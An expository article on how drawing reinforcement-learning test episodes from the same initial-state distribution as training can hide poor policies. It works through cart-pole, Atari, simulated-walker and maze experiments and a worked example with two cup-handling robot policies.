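# How shared training and test starting states can hide poor policies in reinforcement learning

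## Initial states, policies and success rates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. It practises in episodes, which are separate attempts at the task. An engineer chooses where the training episodes start, and whoever later designs the test very often takes its starting points from the same source. The agent can then reach a high success rate even though it behaves badly in situations it will meet in use, because it never encountered those situations in training or testing.

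### A cart and a pole

The cart-pole is a standard teaching example in which a cart runs along a short track and a pole hangs from it on a free hinge. A motor pushes the cart left or right, but nothing drives the pole directly. The task is to swing the pole up from hanging and then keep it balanced. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained two policies to control a real cart-pole in their laboratory, one to swing the pole up and another to keep it upright.

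A *state* is a complete description of the system at one moment. Here it consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle from upright and angular velocity. An *action* is what the agent can do in a state. Every hundredth of a second, the agent chooses a voltage between −10 and +10 to apply to the motor. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action. Xu and Tran's policy is a neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs a voltage. The reward is 1 for every step on which the cart is within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pole is within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, or 20 seconds.

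The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Xu and Tran multiply by a discount factor γ of 0.99 at each step, so a reward one second away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The *value* of a state s under a policy π is the return to expect if an episode begins in s and the agent follows π from there:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

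The *initial-state distribution* specifies how likely each initial state is. Xu and Tran draw each of the four numbers uniformly between −0.08 and +0.08. The pole therefore starts within about 4.6 degrees of vertical and nearly at rest, which is roughly how an experiment in their laboratory begins. By contrast, the pole in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) can start at any angle and is often already moving.

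### A score belongs to a policy and a distribution

Average the value over the initial states, weighting each by its probability, and the result is the score:

J(π, μ) = E[ V(s₀) ], with s₀ drawn from μ

μ is the initial-state distribution. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines the same quantity under a different letter. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, and rewards are not discounted, then V(s) is the probability of success from s, and J is the success rate over infinitely many test episodes. A real test estimates J from a finite number of episodes.

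A policy's success rate, J, depends on the starting states as well as the policy. For example, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) describe two cart-pole tasks in the widely used simulation package *dm_control*. Both use the same physical model, but the pole starts near upright in "balance" and pointing down in "swing-up". Each episode has 1,000 steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. A policy that can only hold an upright pole might score close to 1,000 in balance but would score far lower in swing-up, even though its network and the physics are the same.

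The same thing happened in *Where It Breaks* (2026), a study of an agent that plays Pac-Man from images. Some training episodes began from saved positions in the middle of a game. In one batch of 132 attempts from eleven such positions, 96 began with at most fifteen ordinary pellets left to eat, including 48 with only one. Success from those positions measures a much shorter task than clearing a full board, and the agent succeeded often in training but less often from the normal start.

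Agarwal and colleagues cite Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) for the result that some single policy is best from every initial state at once, but training may not find it. A policy that never lets the pole drop can reach the highest possible J for upright starts whatever it would do with a hanging pole, because hanging starts carry no weight in that average. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) warns that when the class of policies is too restricted to contain the ideal one, the best policy in the class for one initial-state distribution may do poorly on another.

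### Initial states and visited states

The agent learns from all the states it passes through, and initial states are only the first of these. The initial-state distribution picks the first state, the policy picks an action, physics produces the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Agarwal and colleagues put the result in a formula for the share of (discounted) time that a policy spends in each state:

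d(s) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + … ]

The first term in the bracket is the probability that an episode starts in s, so every possible initial state is among the visited states. Any other state is visited only if the policy and the physics lead there. This is why *Contrastive Initial State Buffer for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that the choice of initial states is often crucial, since it determines the overall distribution of runs and so may affect how fast and how well the agent learns.

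During training, a policy can visit states well outside the range of its initial states. When Xu and Tran gently tapped the balanced pole by hand, their policy recovered from tilts of up to about 14 degrees, three times the widest starting angle. Presumably the pole had tipped that far often enough early in training, while the policy was still bad. As a policy improves, though, it visits a narrower range of states because the pole tilts less often.

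The *target region* is the part of the state space where the policy must behave well. For the cart-pole, this might be every pole angle that an accidental bump could produce. *Coverage* is how much of that region the agent visits during training.

### Where initial states come from

In simulation, a reset function supplies the initial states. The one in Tassa and colleagues' package samples from an initial-state distribution at the start of each episode. Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, a cart-pole simulation, adds a little uniform noise to a fixed position and velocity, and a single parameter sets the size of the noise. A random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, makes such a start repeatable. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, takes its ordinary starts from 500 seeds shared by all the policies under comparison. Of these seeds, 437 passed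 a validity check that the researchers had fixed before running that evaluation. Seeds can determine whole game levels as well as positions.

On hardware there is no reset function to call. A person moves the cart back to the middle of the track, or puts the cup and the plate back on the table in front of the robot arm, and the initial-state distribution is whatever that person's habits make it. (For a language model, the prompt plays the part of the initial state.)

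Researchers often choose starting states mainly for reasons other than how closely they match real use. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that a narrow range of starting states made learning quicker in simulated walking. Tassa and colleagues' robot-hand task begins 10% of episodes with the object already in the gripper or at its destination, to help the agent discover the reward. This is reasonable for training, but testing with the same reset function includes those easier episodes in the score.

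### Three ways to test

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts evaluations by whether the training and test conditions are identical, are different draws from one distribution, or come from different distributions. The same three categories can be applied to initial states.

The simplest way to measure a policy's success rate is to run it from its *training starts*, the initial states from which it learned. Kirk and colleagues note that much research on Atari games and simulated robots tested policies in exactly the same environment used for training. Xu and Tran measure success this way to decide when to end training, stopping when the policy holds the pole for the full 20 seconds in 95% of 5,000 episodes. This is a sensible stopping rule because it measures how well the agent has learned what it practised.

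A more careful evaluator uses *held-out starts*, drawn from the same distribution as the training starts but kept out of training. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), the training and test environments differ only in their initial states, which are sampled separately from one distribution. *Explore-Go* (2024) uses the same setup and describes it as common in research on generalization. *CAPABLE* (2026), which studies robot arms with faulty joints, set the test starts aside before training and ran every method on the same 300 held-out episodes for each combination of task and fault. Such tests catch memorization, which is a real danger. Kirk and colleagues cite several studies in which policies failed on random seeds that were not used in training.

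The usual summary is the *generalization gap*, the score from training starts minus the score from test starts. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting it only alongside the test score. A policy that acts at random has a gap of zero, and another policy may too if its test starts happen to be easier than its training starts.

Tests from training starts and tests from held-out starts both take their initial states from μ, so a state with zero probability under μ affects neither score unless the policy reaches it during an episode. More test episodes do not help, because even five million fresh draws from Xu and Tran's range would contain no hanging pole. The generalization gap could be exactly zero even if the policy could not lift one. That range is small compared with the full-circle distribution in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*. By simple multiplication, only about one start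 in 77,000 from that distribution would fall within Xu and Tran's limits on all four numbers.

To detect poor performance hidden by shared starting states, the evaluator needs a *shifted test distribution*, one that deliberately differs from the training distribution. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first ran a pretrained policy 100 times in each simulated building to find out which rooms it could reach. The study then placed the agent being tested at ten random positions in each of those rooms, where success often required a quite different route from the one that worked from the original start. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) writes the start distribution as a subscript on J and measures robustness by the score under a second, broader distribution.

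A shifted test also leaves out any starting states to which its distribution gives zero probability. Its score is harder to interpret too, because a lower J may reflect a harder start rather than a worse policy. Even a perfect policy spends the first seconds swinging a hanging pole upright, so it collects fewer points for holding it there. The distribution of *deployment starts*, the initial states the policy will meet in use, matters most in the end, but the evaluator often knows it only roughly.

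### Other changes between training and use

Initial states are one of several things that can change after training. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) breaks a single step of interaction into five components, each of which can change while the others stay fixed.

| Component | What it determines | A change, for the cart-pole |
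|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | The state at reset | The pole starts hanging instead of upright |
| Observation mechanism | How a state appears to the agent | The angle sensor reads two degrees off |
| Policy implementation | How the trained network produces actions on the actual machine | A cheaper chip rounds the network's numbers |
| Transition dynamics | Which state follows a given state and action | The pole is heavier, or a wheel slips |
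| Reward mechanism | The reward for a given step | Points come only within 0.1 radians of upright |

They then ask whether the change happens between training and evaluation, during continuing interaction, or both. When a fixed policy is used from new initial states, the change happens between training and evaluation.

The separation matters because a policy may handle one change and fail under another. Xu and Tran's first swing-up controller worked in a deterministic simulation, but on the real cart it switched the voltage between extremes and broke the plastic wheels in about two seconds. Xu and Tran suspect that signal noise and a mismatch between the model and the machine caused the failure. If so, testing other initial states in that simulation would probably not have exposed the fault.

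Wibowo and colleagues changed one component at a time in a grid world, a simulated board on which the agent walks to a goal. After 250 episodes they moved the agent's starting position from the bottom side to the right side and left the goal and obstacles unchanged. With DQN, a standard learning algorithm, average success fell from 96% over the last 50 episodes before the move to 55% over the 150 after it. When they instead set the obstacles moving, DQN's success was 80%. PPO, another standard algorithm, did worse with moving obstacles than with a new start. Its success fell from 73% to 46% with moving obstacles and to 59% after the change of start. These figures are averages of five runs that varied widely, and they do not measure how a frozen policy would have performed, because the agents kept learning after the change. Still, the results make a claim of general robustness hard to defend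 if it rests on only one kind of change.

In the taxonomy, the initial state includes anything fixed at reset, so a new road layout or wall colour is an initial-state shift, just as a new position is. Differences in the states visited after reset do not count, because Wibowo and colleagues treat them as consequences of learning or of some other change. On that reading, a tap on the pole halfway through an episode is a change in dynamics.

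V(s) depends on the state and not on how the system reached it, so an evaluator can test the effect of a tap by starting an episode with the pole already tilted. *RoboRecover* (2026) applies this idea to robot arms. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, all six policies tested succeeded in at least 85% of trials from the predefined initial states. The best policy succeeded in 64% of trials that started from states reconstructed partway through an execution that had gone off course.

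## How testing from the training starts hides a poorer policy

Suppose an engineer has trained two policies, P and Q, for a robot arm that puts cups on a shelf, and must choose one to install. The starting states fall into region A, where the cup stands upright, and region B, where it lies on its side. Region A contains 95% of the training starts, and region B contains the other 5%.

| Policy | Success from A | Success from B | Score with 5% of starts in B | Score with 40% of starts in B |
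|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99% | 20% | 95.05% | 67.4% |
| Q | 95% | 90% | 94.75% | 93.0% |

Each score is an average of the two success rates, weighted by how often each region comes up. In the training mix, P scores 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9505 and Q scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.9475. The engineer tests from the training starts, sees P ahead by 0.3 percentage points, and installs P. In the kitchen where the arm is used, 40% of the cups lie on their side, and P fails about one time in three, while Q would have failed about one time in fourteen.

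Testing from held-out starts would probably not have helped. Among 1,000 of them, about 50 would come from region B, and on average P would complete 950.5 episodes and Q 947.5, a gap well within chance variation. Sorting the same episodes by region makes the difference clear, because P succeeds in about 10 of the 50 episodes from region B and Q in about 45. The engineer's results already contained this evidence, but averaging over all episodes hid it.

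### Where the ranking flips

Write w for the share of starts in region B. The two scores are then

J(P) = 0.99(1 − w) + 0.20w = 0.99 − 0.79w

J(Q) = 0.95(1 − w) + 0.90w = 0.95 − 0.05w

The two policies score equally when 0.74w = 0.04, which gives w ≈ 0.054, and Q scores higher only when w is above that. The training share of 5% is just below it, so P scores higher when tested from the training starts. In general, if P leads by a in region A and Q leads by b in region B, the ranking flips at w = a / (a + b). If Q led by only 10 points in region B instead of 70, it would overtake P only once about 29% of the starts came from that region.

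Neither P nor Q is better in every state. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that comparing policies state by state gives only a partial order, in which some pairs cannot be ranked because each policy has the higher value in some states. Ranking such a pair requires weighting the states, and the weights determine which states the agent favours when it cannot do well in all of them. The paper is about agents that run without episodes, but the point about weights also applies to P and Q.

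Success on real robots can depend just as much on the starting conditions. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two policies, both learned from human demonstrations, on folding a T-shirt with a pair of robot arms. Each policy ran five times from each of five fixed initial conditions. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the conditions and mostly failed from a fourth. An evaluator who happened to start one policy mainly from easy conditions and the other mainly from hard ones could have concluded that the first was far better.

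### Rare regions weigh little in the average

With the training mix of starting states, raising success in region B from 20% to 90% adds 3.5 points to the score, while raising success in region A from 95% to 99% adds 3.8 points. A training algorithm that maximizes the score and can make only one of these improvements should therefore choose the 4-point gain in success in region A over the 70-point gain in region B.

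The score from the ordinary starts hardly changes when the policy improves at unlikely states, even though the agent may need that improvement to come close to the best possible score. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as the fundamental problem with policy gradient methods, a standard family of training methods.

### The agent learns nothing directly from states it never visits

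A policy gradient method repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the score fastest. Up to a constant factor, Kakade and Langford write that direction as

∇J ∝ Σₛ d(s) × Σₐ ∇π(a|s) × U(s, a)

Here d(s) is the share of discounted time the policy spends in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there, and U(s, a) is the expected return after it does. If d(s) is zero, the state drops out of the sum. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training on other states still changes what the policy does in an unvisited one. The change may improve the policy there, but if it doesn't, no reward from that state corrects it.

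The agent also cannot rely on reaching the missing states by chance. Kakade and Langford describe a row of states with the goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, an agent that starts at the far end and acts at random needs on the order of 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

Learning can also make an agent visit some states less. In another of their examples, with only two states, i and j, the agent at first spends 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. What it learns in i makes it stay there more often, so it visits j less and learns more slowly there. The share of time in j falls as low as about one in ten million, while the average reward stays on a long plateau. The same could happen to the cup-handling arm if it learned early to avoid knocking cups over. It would then practise on fallen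 cups only in the 5% of episodes that began with one.

Methods that estimate the value of each state have a similar imbalance. *Discerning Temporal Difference Learning* describes how, in the standard method TD(λ), most updates go to frequently visited states, typically those near the start.

*Discerning Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) adds that the most important states are often rarely visited, because reaching a goal can take a lot of effort.

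### A limited network favours frequent states

Imagine a policy with a single adjustable number x, the strength of the arm's grip. Upright cups need x = 1 and fallen cups need x = 0, and the cost of a wrong grip is the square of the error. Training on the 95/5 mix minimizes

0.95(x − 1)² + 0.05x²

and settles at x = 0.95. The squared error is 0.0025 for upright cups and 0.9025 for fallen ones, 361 times as much. With a second adjustable number, one for each region, the policy could get both grips exactly right, and any mix that included some fallen cups would lead to the same answer.

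Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) explain in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* that when a policy can come closer to the ideal action in one state only by moving further from it in another, the weighting of states determines which one gains. The weighting hardly matters if the policy can represent the ideal action everywhere, as long as every state has some weight. Many algorithms learn from a store of recent experience, so they weight each state by how often it appears there. Chan and colleagues observe that these algorithms still perform reasonably well, perhaps because their networks are large. Limited capacity is therefore probably a weaker explanation for a large modern network than for a small controller, although size does not help with states that are missing from the data.

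### A memorized sequence can be enough

If every episode begins in the same state, and the same action always has the same result, a fixed list of actions produces the same episode every time. A robot policy can then pick up a cup in 100% of tests by replaying one list that works, without using any information about where the cup is. If the cup is moved five centimetres, the gripper misses it. Testing on held-out starts cannot reveal this weakness when the distribution contains only one initial state.

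*Where It Breaks* mentions an earlier Pac-Man system that memorized successful action sequences, which did not generalize, for an experiment on maximum scores. A neural network can memorize a path in a similar way without storing a list, by learning the right action for each state along it. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents on game levels in a fixed order, then tested them with the order randomized and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

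*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that the usual ways of adding randomness do not necessarily prevent or even detect overfitting. Agents that all earned the best possible reward in training could still perform very differently in the test.

### Yes-or-no success leaves out time and quality

Suppose two policies both put every cup on the shelf, one in 60 steps and the other in 150. With a limit of 200 steps, both have a 100% success rate. A discounted score would show the difference. If the only reward is 1 on completion and γ is 0.99, the faster policy scores about 0.55 and the slower one about 0.22.

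The slower policy can start to fail when the starting states change. If cups are twice as far away in deployment as in training, and each policy takes twice as long, the faster policy needs 120 steps and still finishes in time, while the slower one needs 300 and runs out of time on every attempt.

Counting successes can also hide rough motion and short-lived results. Kress-Gazit and colleagues measured how smoothly the arm moved as it approached a bowl, on a scale where more negative means less smooth. Two successful runs of the same policy scored −2.72 and −11.13. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robot learning, starts its test episodes from the standard reset distribution. It counts an episode as successful if the arm meets the success condition at any step, so an arm that briefly lifts an object passes even if it then drops it.

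### Starts that are too narrow and starts that are too easy

Training starts can be too narrow, as when a cart-pole always begins upright or a robot arm is trained only on upright cups. *Learning to Locomote* found that simulated walkers scored lower when their joints began at a wider range of angles than in training. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) warns more generally that high reward in a restricted setting may not carry over to the rest of a very large state space.

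Drawing the starts at random from a much broader range can hide a poor policy in another way. Suppose a robot has to drive down a 100-metre corridor to a charging dock, always starting at the far end when in use, and has a 1% chance of getting stuck in each metre. Its chance of success from d metres away is 0.99 to the power d, which is 37% from the far end. Averaged over starts spread evenly along the corridor, it is 63%. If half of the starts lie within ten metres of the dock and the other half are spread evenly, the average rises to 79%. The same robot gets these higher averages, even though the starts cover the whole corridor, because most of them are easier than the one it faces in use.

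In both faults, as with P and Q, the test puts too little weight on the states where the policy has to work, but the two need different checks. A broader test can expose a policy that has only practised upright cups. In the corridor, more random starts would only add more easy trips, so the evaluator has to run the far-end start separately or group the results by distance, as *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) does after testing from every valid start for every goal.

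The saved Pac-Man positions in *Where It Breaks* were too easy in this sense, even though they came from shortly before the agent lost a life. In the batch where most of these restarts began with few pellets left, the agent cleared the maze on all 192 first attempts. The best clear rate was 81.25% on unfamiliar mazes from the last and hardest stage of training, played from the normal start. The two figures come from different training runs and different mazes, so the shorter task may not explain the whole gap.

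Starting near the goal can still be a good way to train. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), a study of an agent for a card game, half of the training episodes are intended to begin partway through a run, more often in the kinds of situation where the agent has recently been losing. Every evaluation, however, is a complete run from an ordinary start.

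### When the training distribution is the right test

One can object that the engineer did nothing wrong. The objective was the score under the training distribution, training maximized that score, and the test measured it. P scores higher under that distribution, so a test from the training starts correctly ranks it higher.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish fitting from overfitting in a way that helps settle this. Their *target distribution* is the range of conditions in which the designer wants good performance. *Fitting* means specializing in the target distribution at the expense of everything else, which they consider always desirable, while *overfitting* means specializing in the evaluation at the expense of the target distribution. They were writing about learning algorithms and whole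 environments, but the distinction applies equally well to a policy and its starting states. The objection therefore holds only if the training starts are themselves the target distribution rather than a stand-in for it.

Sometimes the training starts match the starts the policy will face in use. A game may always begin in the same way, and a factory fixture may hold every part in the same position. If only 5% of the cups in the kitchen lay on their side, P would fail on three fewer cups per thousand than Q, making it the better choice if failures in both regions were equally serious. Suppose a failure in region B counts k times as much as one in region A. The expected weighted failure per attempt is then 0.0095 + 0.04k for P and 0.0475 + 0.005k for Q, so Q is better once k exceeds about 1.09. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) allows for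 such differences when estimating values by letting the user assign each state an "interest", which counts alongside how often the state occurs.

A related defence is based on how the agent learns. *PIPer* (2025) trains a language model to write scripts that set up the software for code repositories, and uses tasks from one benchmark for both training and evaluation. It argues that the model cannot trivially memorize correct answers, because it sees only reward scores and never a correct script. But the rewards carry information about those particular tasks, so an agent can learn what works on them by trial and error without ever being shown a solution. *PIPer* also reports a check in which the model was trained on 228 repositories and 96 others were held out. It found no strong indication of memorization, and also tested the model on other benchmarks.

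The objection fails when the designer chose the training starts for convenience or faster learning, or knew the deployment starts only roughly. Whiteson and colleagues give the example of a helicopter whose designer has limited information about the wind it will face. An agent can do well under the assumed distribution and poorly under the true one. A rough match is not enough to rank P and Q correctly, since region B has 5% of the training starts and the ranking flips at 5.4%. The engineer would have to record about 3,000 cups in the kitchen to estimate region B's share with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

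Starting conditions that once matched can also stop matching. After someone reorganized their laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran one of the shirt-folding policies from four of the earlier initial conditions. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier runs from those conditions, but now it succeeded in none of 8. They had matched the shirt's position, so they suspected some other change in the surroundings. If an agent runs for months without a reset, we may learn little from even a perfect match at the start. Naik and colleagues note that such an agent may never return to its start states, or even come near them.

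The theory doesn't require training and testing to use the same distribution of starting states. Agarwal and colleagues use one symbol for the distribution from which an algorithm starts its training and another for the distribution under which they judge the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends different distributions for training, validation and final testing. A final test should resemble actual use, and training starts sometimes do, so different distributions aren't always better. For computer networks, the textbook advises holding out link failures and days of heavy load as well as random seeds, which makes sense because a working network will experience failures and heavy load.

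An engineer who does not know how many cups will be lying down can still compare the worst outcome of each choice. Q scores at most 4 points below P, in a kitchen where every cup stands upright, but P can score 70 points below Q.

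## Experiments on control tasks and games

Between 2015 and 2020, several research groups tested agents from starting states not used in training. They used Atari games, simulated robots and small mazes, with networks that are tiny by today's standards. Poor performance from new starting states has persisted with larger networks and newer methods. When experimenters moved an agent's starting position in a 2025 experiment, its success rate fell from 89% to 15%, one of the largest drops.

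### Atari games that always began the same way

The Arcade Learning Environment is a software platform on which agents play games written for the Atari 2600 console. Because the console had no source of random numbers, almost every game in the platform's original form began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) exploited this with a program called the Brute, which stores in a tree every sequence of actions and screens it has seen. It replays the best sequence and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one. After 50 million frames of play it averaged 6,909 points at the game Asterix, while DQN averaged 3,501. Under an earlier test protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

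Researchers first tried to fix this by varying the starting state. Mnih and colleagues (2015) began each test episode with a random number of "no-ops", steps on which the agent does nothing, so the game had advanced a little before the agent began to act. Machado and colleagues found this too weak, because the idle steps have no effect in the game Freeway, and in every game the rest of the episode stays deterministic. If the number of idle steps ranges from 0 to 30, a program needs to memorize at most 31 action sequences, one for each starting state.

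In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) took starting states from human play. For each of 49 games, they picked 100 random points in a professional player's game and let the agent continue from there. They tested DQN and Gorila, a version of DQN that learns from 100 copies of the game running in parallel. They scaled the scores so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and a professional player gets 100.

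| Game | DQN, no-op starts | DQN, human starts | Gorila, no-op starts | Gorila, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 43 | 7 | 36 | 11 |
| Crazy Climber | 419 | 179 | 305 | 241 |
| Gopher | 400 | 120 | 243 | 200 |
| Zaxxon | 54 | 4 | 78 | 71 |

DQN scored lower on this scale from human starts than from no-op starts in 43 of the 49 games. From human starts, it did worse than random play in seven games, which never happened from no-op starts. In Wizard of Wor, for example, DQN scored 3,393 points from no-op starts, compared with 564 for random play. From human starts, it scored 246, compared with 804 for random play.

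The change of starts also affected which agent looked better. Gorila beat DQN in 31 games from no-op starts and in 41 from human starts. The order reversed in ten games, each time in Gorila's favour. Nair and colleagues suggest that Gorila handled human starts better because its 100 parallel players had passed through many more states. That is plausible, but the time limits also differed. An episode could last five minutes from a no-op start and thirty minutes from a human start, including the human's play, so the starting states may not account for the whole difference.

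Human starts have drawbacks. Machado and colleagues point out that the choice of starts can reflect the researcher's bias. Scores from different starts are also hard to compare. For example, an agent can win 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it takes over late in the game.

Machado and colleagues preferred "sticky actions", which keep the starting state fixed but add randomness to the rest of the episode. At every step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorized sequence changes action twenty times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 at Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 at Space Invaders. DQN's average went from 3,501 to 3,123 at Asterix and from 673 to 687 at Space Invaders.

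Each method also trained with sticky actions in this comparison, so the figures show which methods can learn in a game with some randomness, but not what happens when randomness first appears after training. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), whose results Machado and colleagues reprint, tested that more directly on 61 games. Agents that had memorized the deterministic games did significantly worse when the test included mild randomness. Agents trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust when conditions varied.

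Machado and colleagues then released a version of the platform with sticky actions and proposed them as the standard for both training and evaluation. They also recommended reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, with no separate test phase, because they wanted agents that keep improving as they play. Under that protocol, training and testing use the same starting states by design, so only the sticky actions can expose a brittle policy.

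### Walkers that could not recover from a push

A similar problem appeared in experiments with simulated robots. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues trained policies on a popular set of tasks in which simulated bodies walk, hop or swim. Very simple policies did well. One policy computed each motor command as a weighted sum of measurements such as joint positions and velocities. It scored 3,651 on the hopping task, compared with 3,668 for a published neural network. On the walking task, the scores were 5,234 and 5,594.

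The policies scored highly but could not handle much variation. The walker walked well from an upright start, but a small disturbance made it fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back after a change of heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues call such policies "trajectory centric" because they work only near the path they followed in training. They blame the design of the tasks, which combined a very narrow range of starting states with rules that ended an episode early. The agent never practises getting up if episodes end when it falls and none begin with it on the ground.

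The researchers therefore redesigned the tasks. The walker now began some episodes lying on the ground, and the swimmer and a four-legged "ant" began facing random directions. The researchers also removed the rules that ended episodes early, adjusted the rewards to suit the new starts, and changed some masses and motor strengths.

The researchers tested the policies by pushing the walker and the hopper for half a second, turning the swimmer by up to 90 degrees either way, and measuring how far each one travelled. All the agents began the test with the same position and velocity, and none had experienced a push during training. Policies trained from diverse starts did best. The redesign changed several things at once, but agents trained without early endings and still from narrow starts did worse, which suggests that the starts themselves made a difference.

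As with the tap on the cart-pole, a push matters only through the state it produces, so an agent that has trained from similar states can recover even if it was never pushed during training.

*Learning to Locomote* later measured the effect by widening the range of starting poses step by step. Each joint began at a random angle within a fraction κ of its full range, so κ = 0 is a single pose and κ = 1 allows any angle the joint can reach. The study trained policies at κ = 0, tested them from wider starts, and compared them with policies trained from those same wider starts. The scores are averages over ten runs.

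| Body | κ in the test | Trained from the same starts as the test | Trained from κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,358.83 | 644.02 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,792.50 | 199.11 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 584.91 | 9.78 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,622.55 | 1,286.58 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995.27 | 396.90 |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139.38 | 1,647.18 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,001.52 | 2,117.88 |

The Walker2D policy trained from a single pose scored 2,459 when tested from that pose but only 9.78 from the widest starts, a drop that testing from the training pose alone would have missed. Some of the drop comes from harder starts, since a body that begins with its legs at odd angles may fall whatever the policy does. The policy trained from the widest starts scored 585, which gives a rough idea of what is achievable there. The comparison is even clearer at κ = 0.3, where the policy trained from those starts scored only 4%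 below 2,459, while the policy trained from one pose lost about three quarters of its score.

These results don't show whether the ranking reverses, as it does for P and Q, the two cup-handling policies, because the published table omits the broadly trained walkers' scores from the single pose. They might do worse there than the narrowly trained walkers, or just as well. The table also gives identical figures, to two decimal places, for Hopper at κ = 0.5 and κ = 1. One row may be a copying error, so it is safer not to treat them as separate results.

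### One training seed, or a hundred

In the walking experiments, the researchers varied how widely the starting states were spread. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, also varied the number of starting states. They used separate random seeds for training and testing, with between 1 and 100 training seeds and always 100 test seeds. An agent with one training seed starts every training episode in the same state. They measured the generalization gap as the average reward per episode on the training seeds minus the average on the test seeds.

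One of their tasks was Thrower, in which a simulated arm throws a ball at a goal box whose position depends on the seed. They tested the trained policies on starting states from the 100 test seeds, then multiplied the initial state by a factor m to spread the starting states more widely. All scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Training seeds | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 100 |
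|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.09 | −97.24 | −101.13 | −110.31 |
| 2 | −74.59 | −78.38 | −78.37 | −84.84 |
| 5 | −52.77 | −54.67 | −53.93 | −64.51 |
| 10 | −53.67 | −54.10 | −56.69 | −70.66 |
| 100 | −49.68 | −51.41 | −50.32 | −58.85 |

Increasing the number of training seeds from one to five raised the test score by about 48 points, while increasing it from five to 100 added only three more. With a single seed, the agent could earn its reward by learning to throw at one place, but the box was in a different place in the test seeds.

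Widening the range of starting states mattered much less. With 100 training seeds, widening it by a factor of 20 reduced performance by less than one point, and a factor of 100 reduced it by about nine. Agents do not always tolerate wider starts, however, as the Walker2D result shows. The factor only describes the new range relative to the old one, and a very small range can still be small after it is multiplied by 20. We need the range in units that are meaningful for the task, such as degrees or centimetres, to judge how demanding a wider test is.

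Zhang and colleagues also checked for memorization by giving the agent partly random rewards during training. They divided the states into three groups and, with a set probability, multiplied the reward in each group by a random number that stayed fixed for each seed. On a cart-pole task, an agent trained on one seed learned the random rewards. An agent trained on 100 seeds had too many to memorize, so it learned the real task until the random rewards completely obscured it.

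### Why added randomness can miss the problem

In 2018, *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested whether random starts or sticky actions would expose any policy that had memorized its training, as seemed reasonable to hope after the Atari work. Its agents moved through mazes, collecting objects that increased their reward and avoiding objects that reduced it. A seed fixed the layout of each maze, and the best possible reward was always 2.1.

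The study trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on new ones. On the easiest kind of maze, the best agents with convolutional networks, which are designed for images, earned the full 2.1 in training regardless of how many mazes they trained on. On new mazes they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. The training score therefore did not show whether an agent had learned to solve mazes in general or only the ones it trained on.

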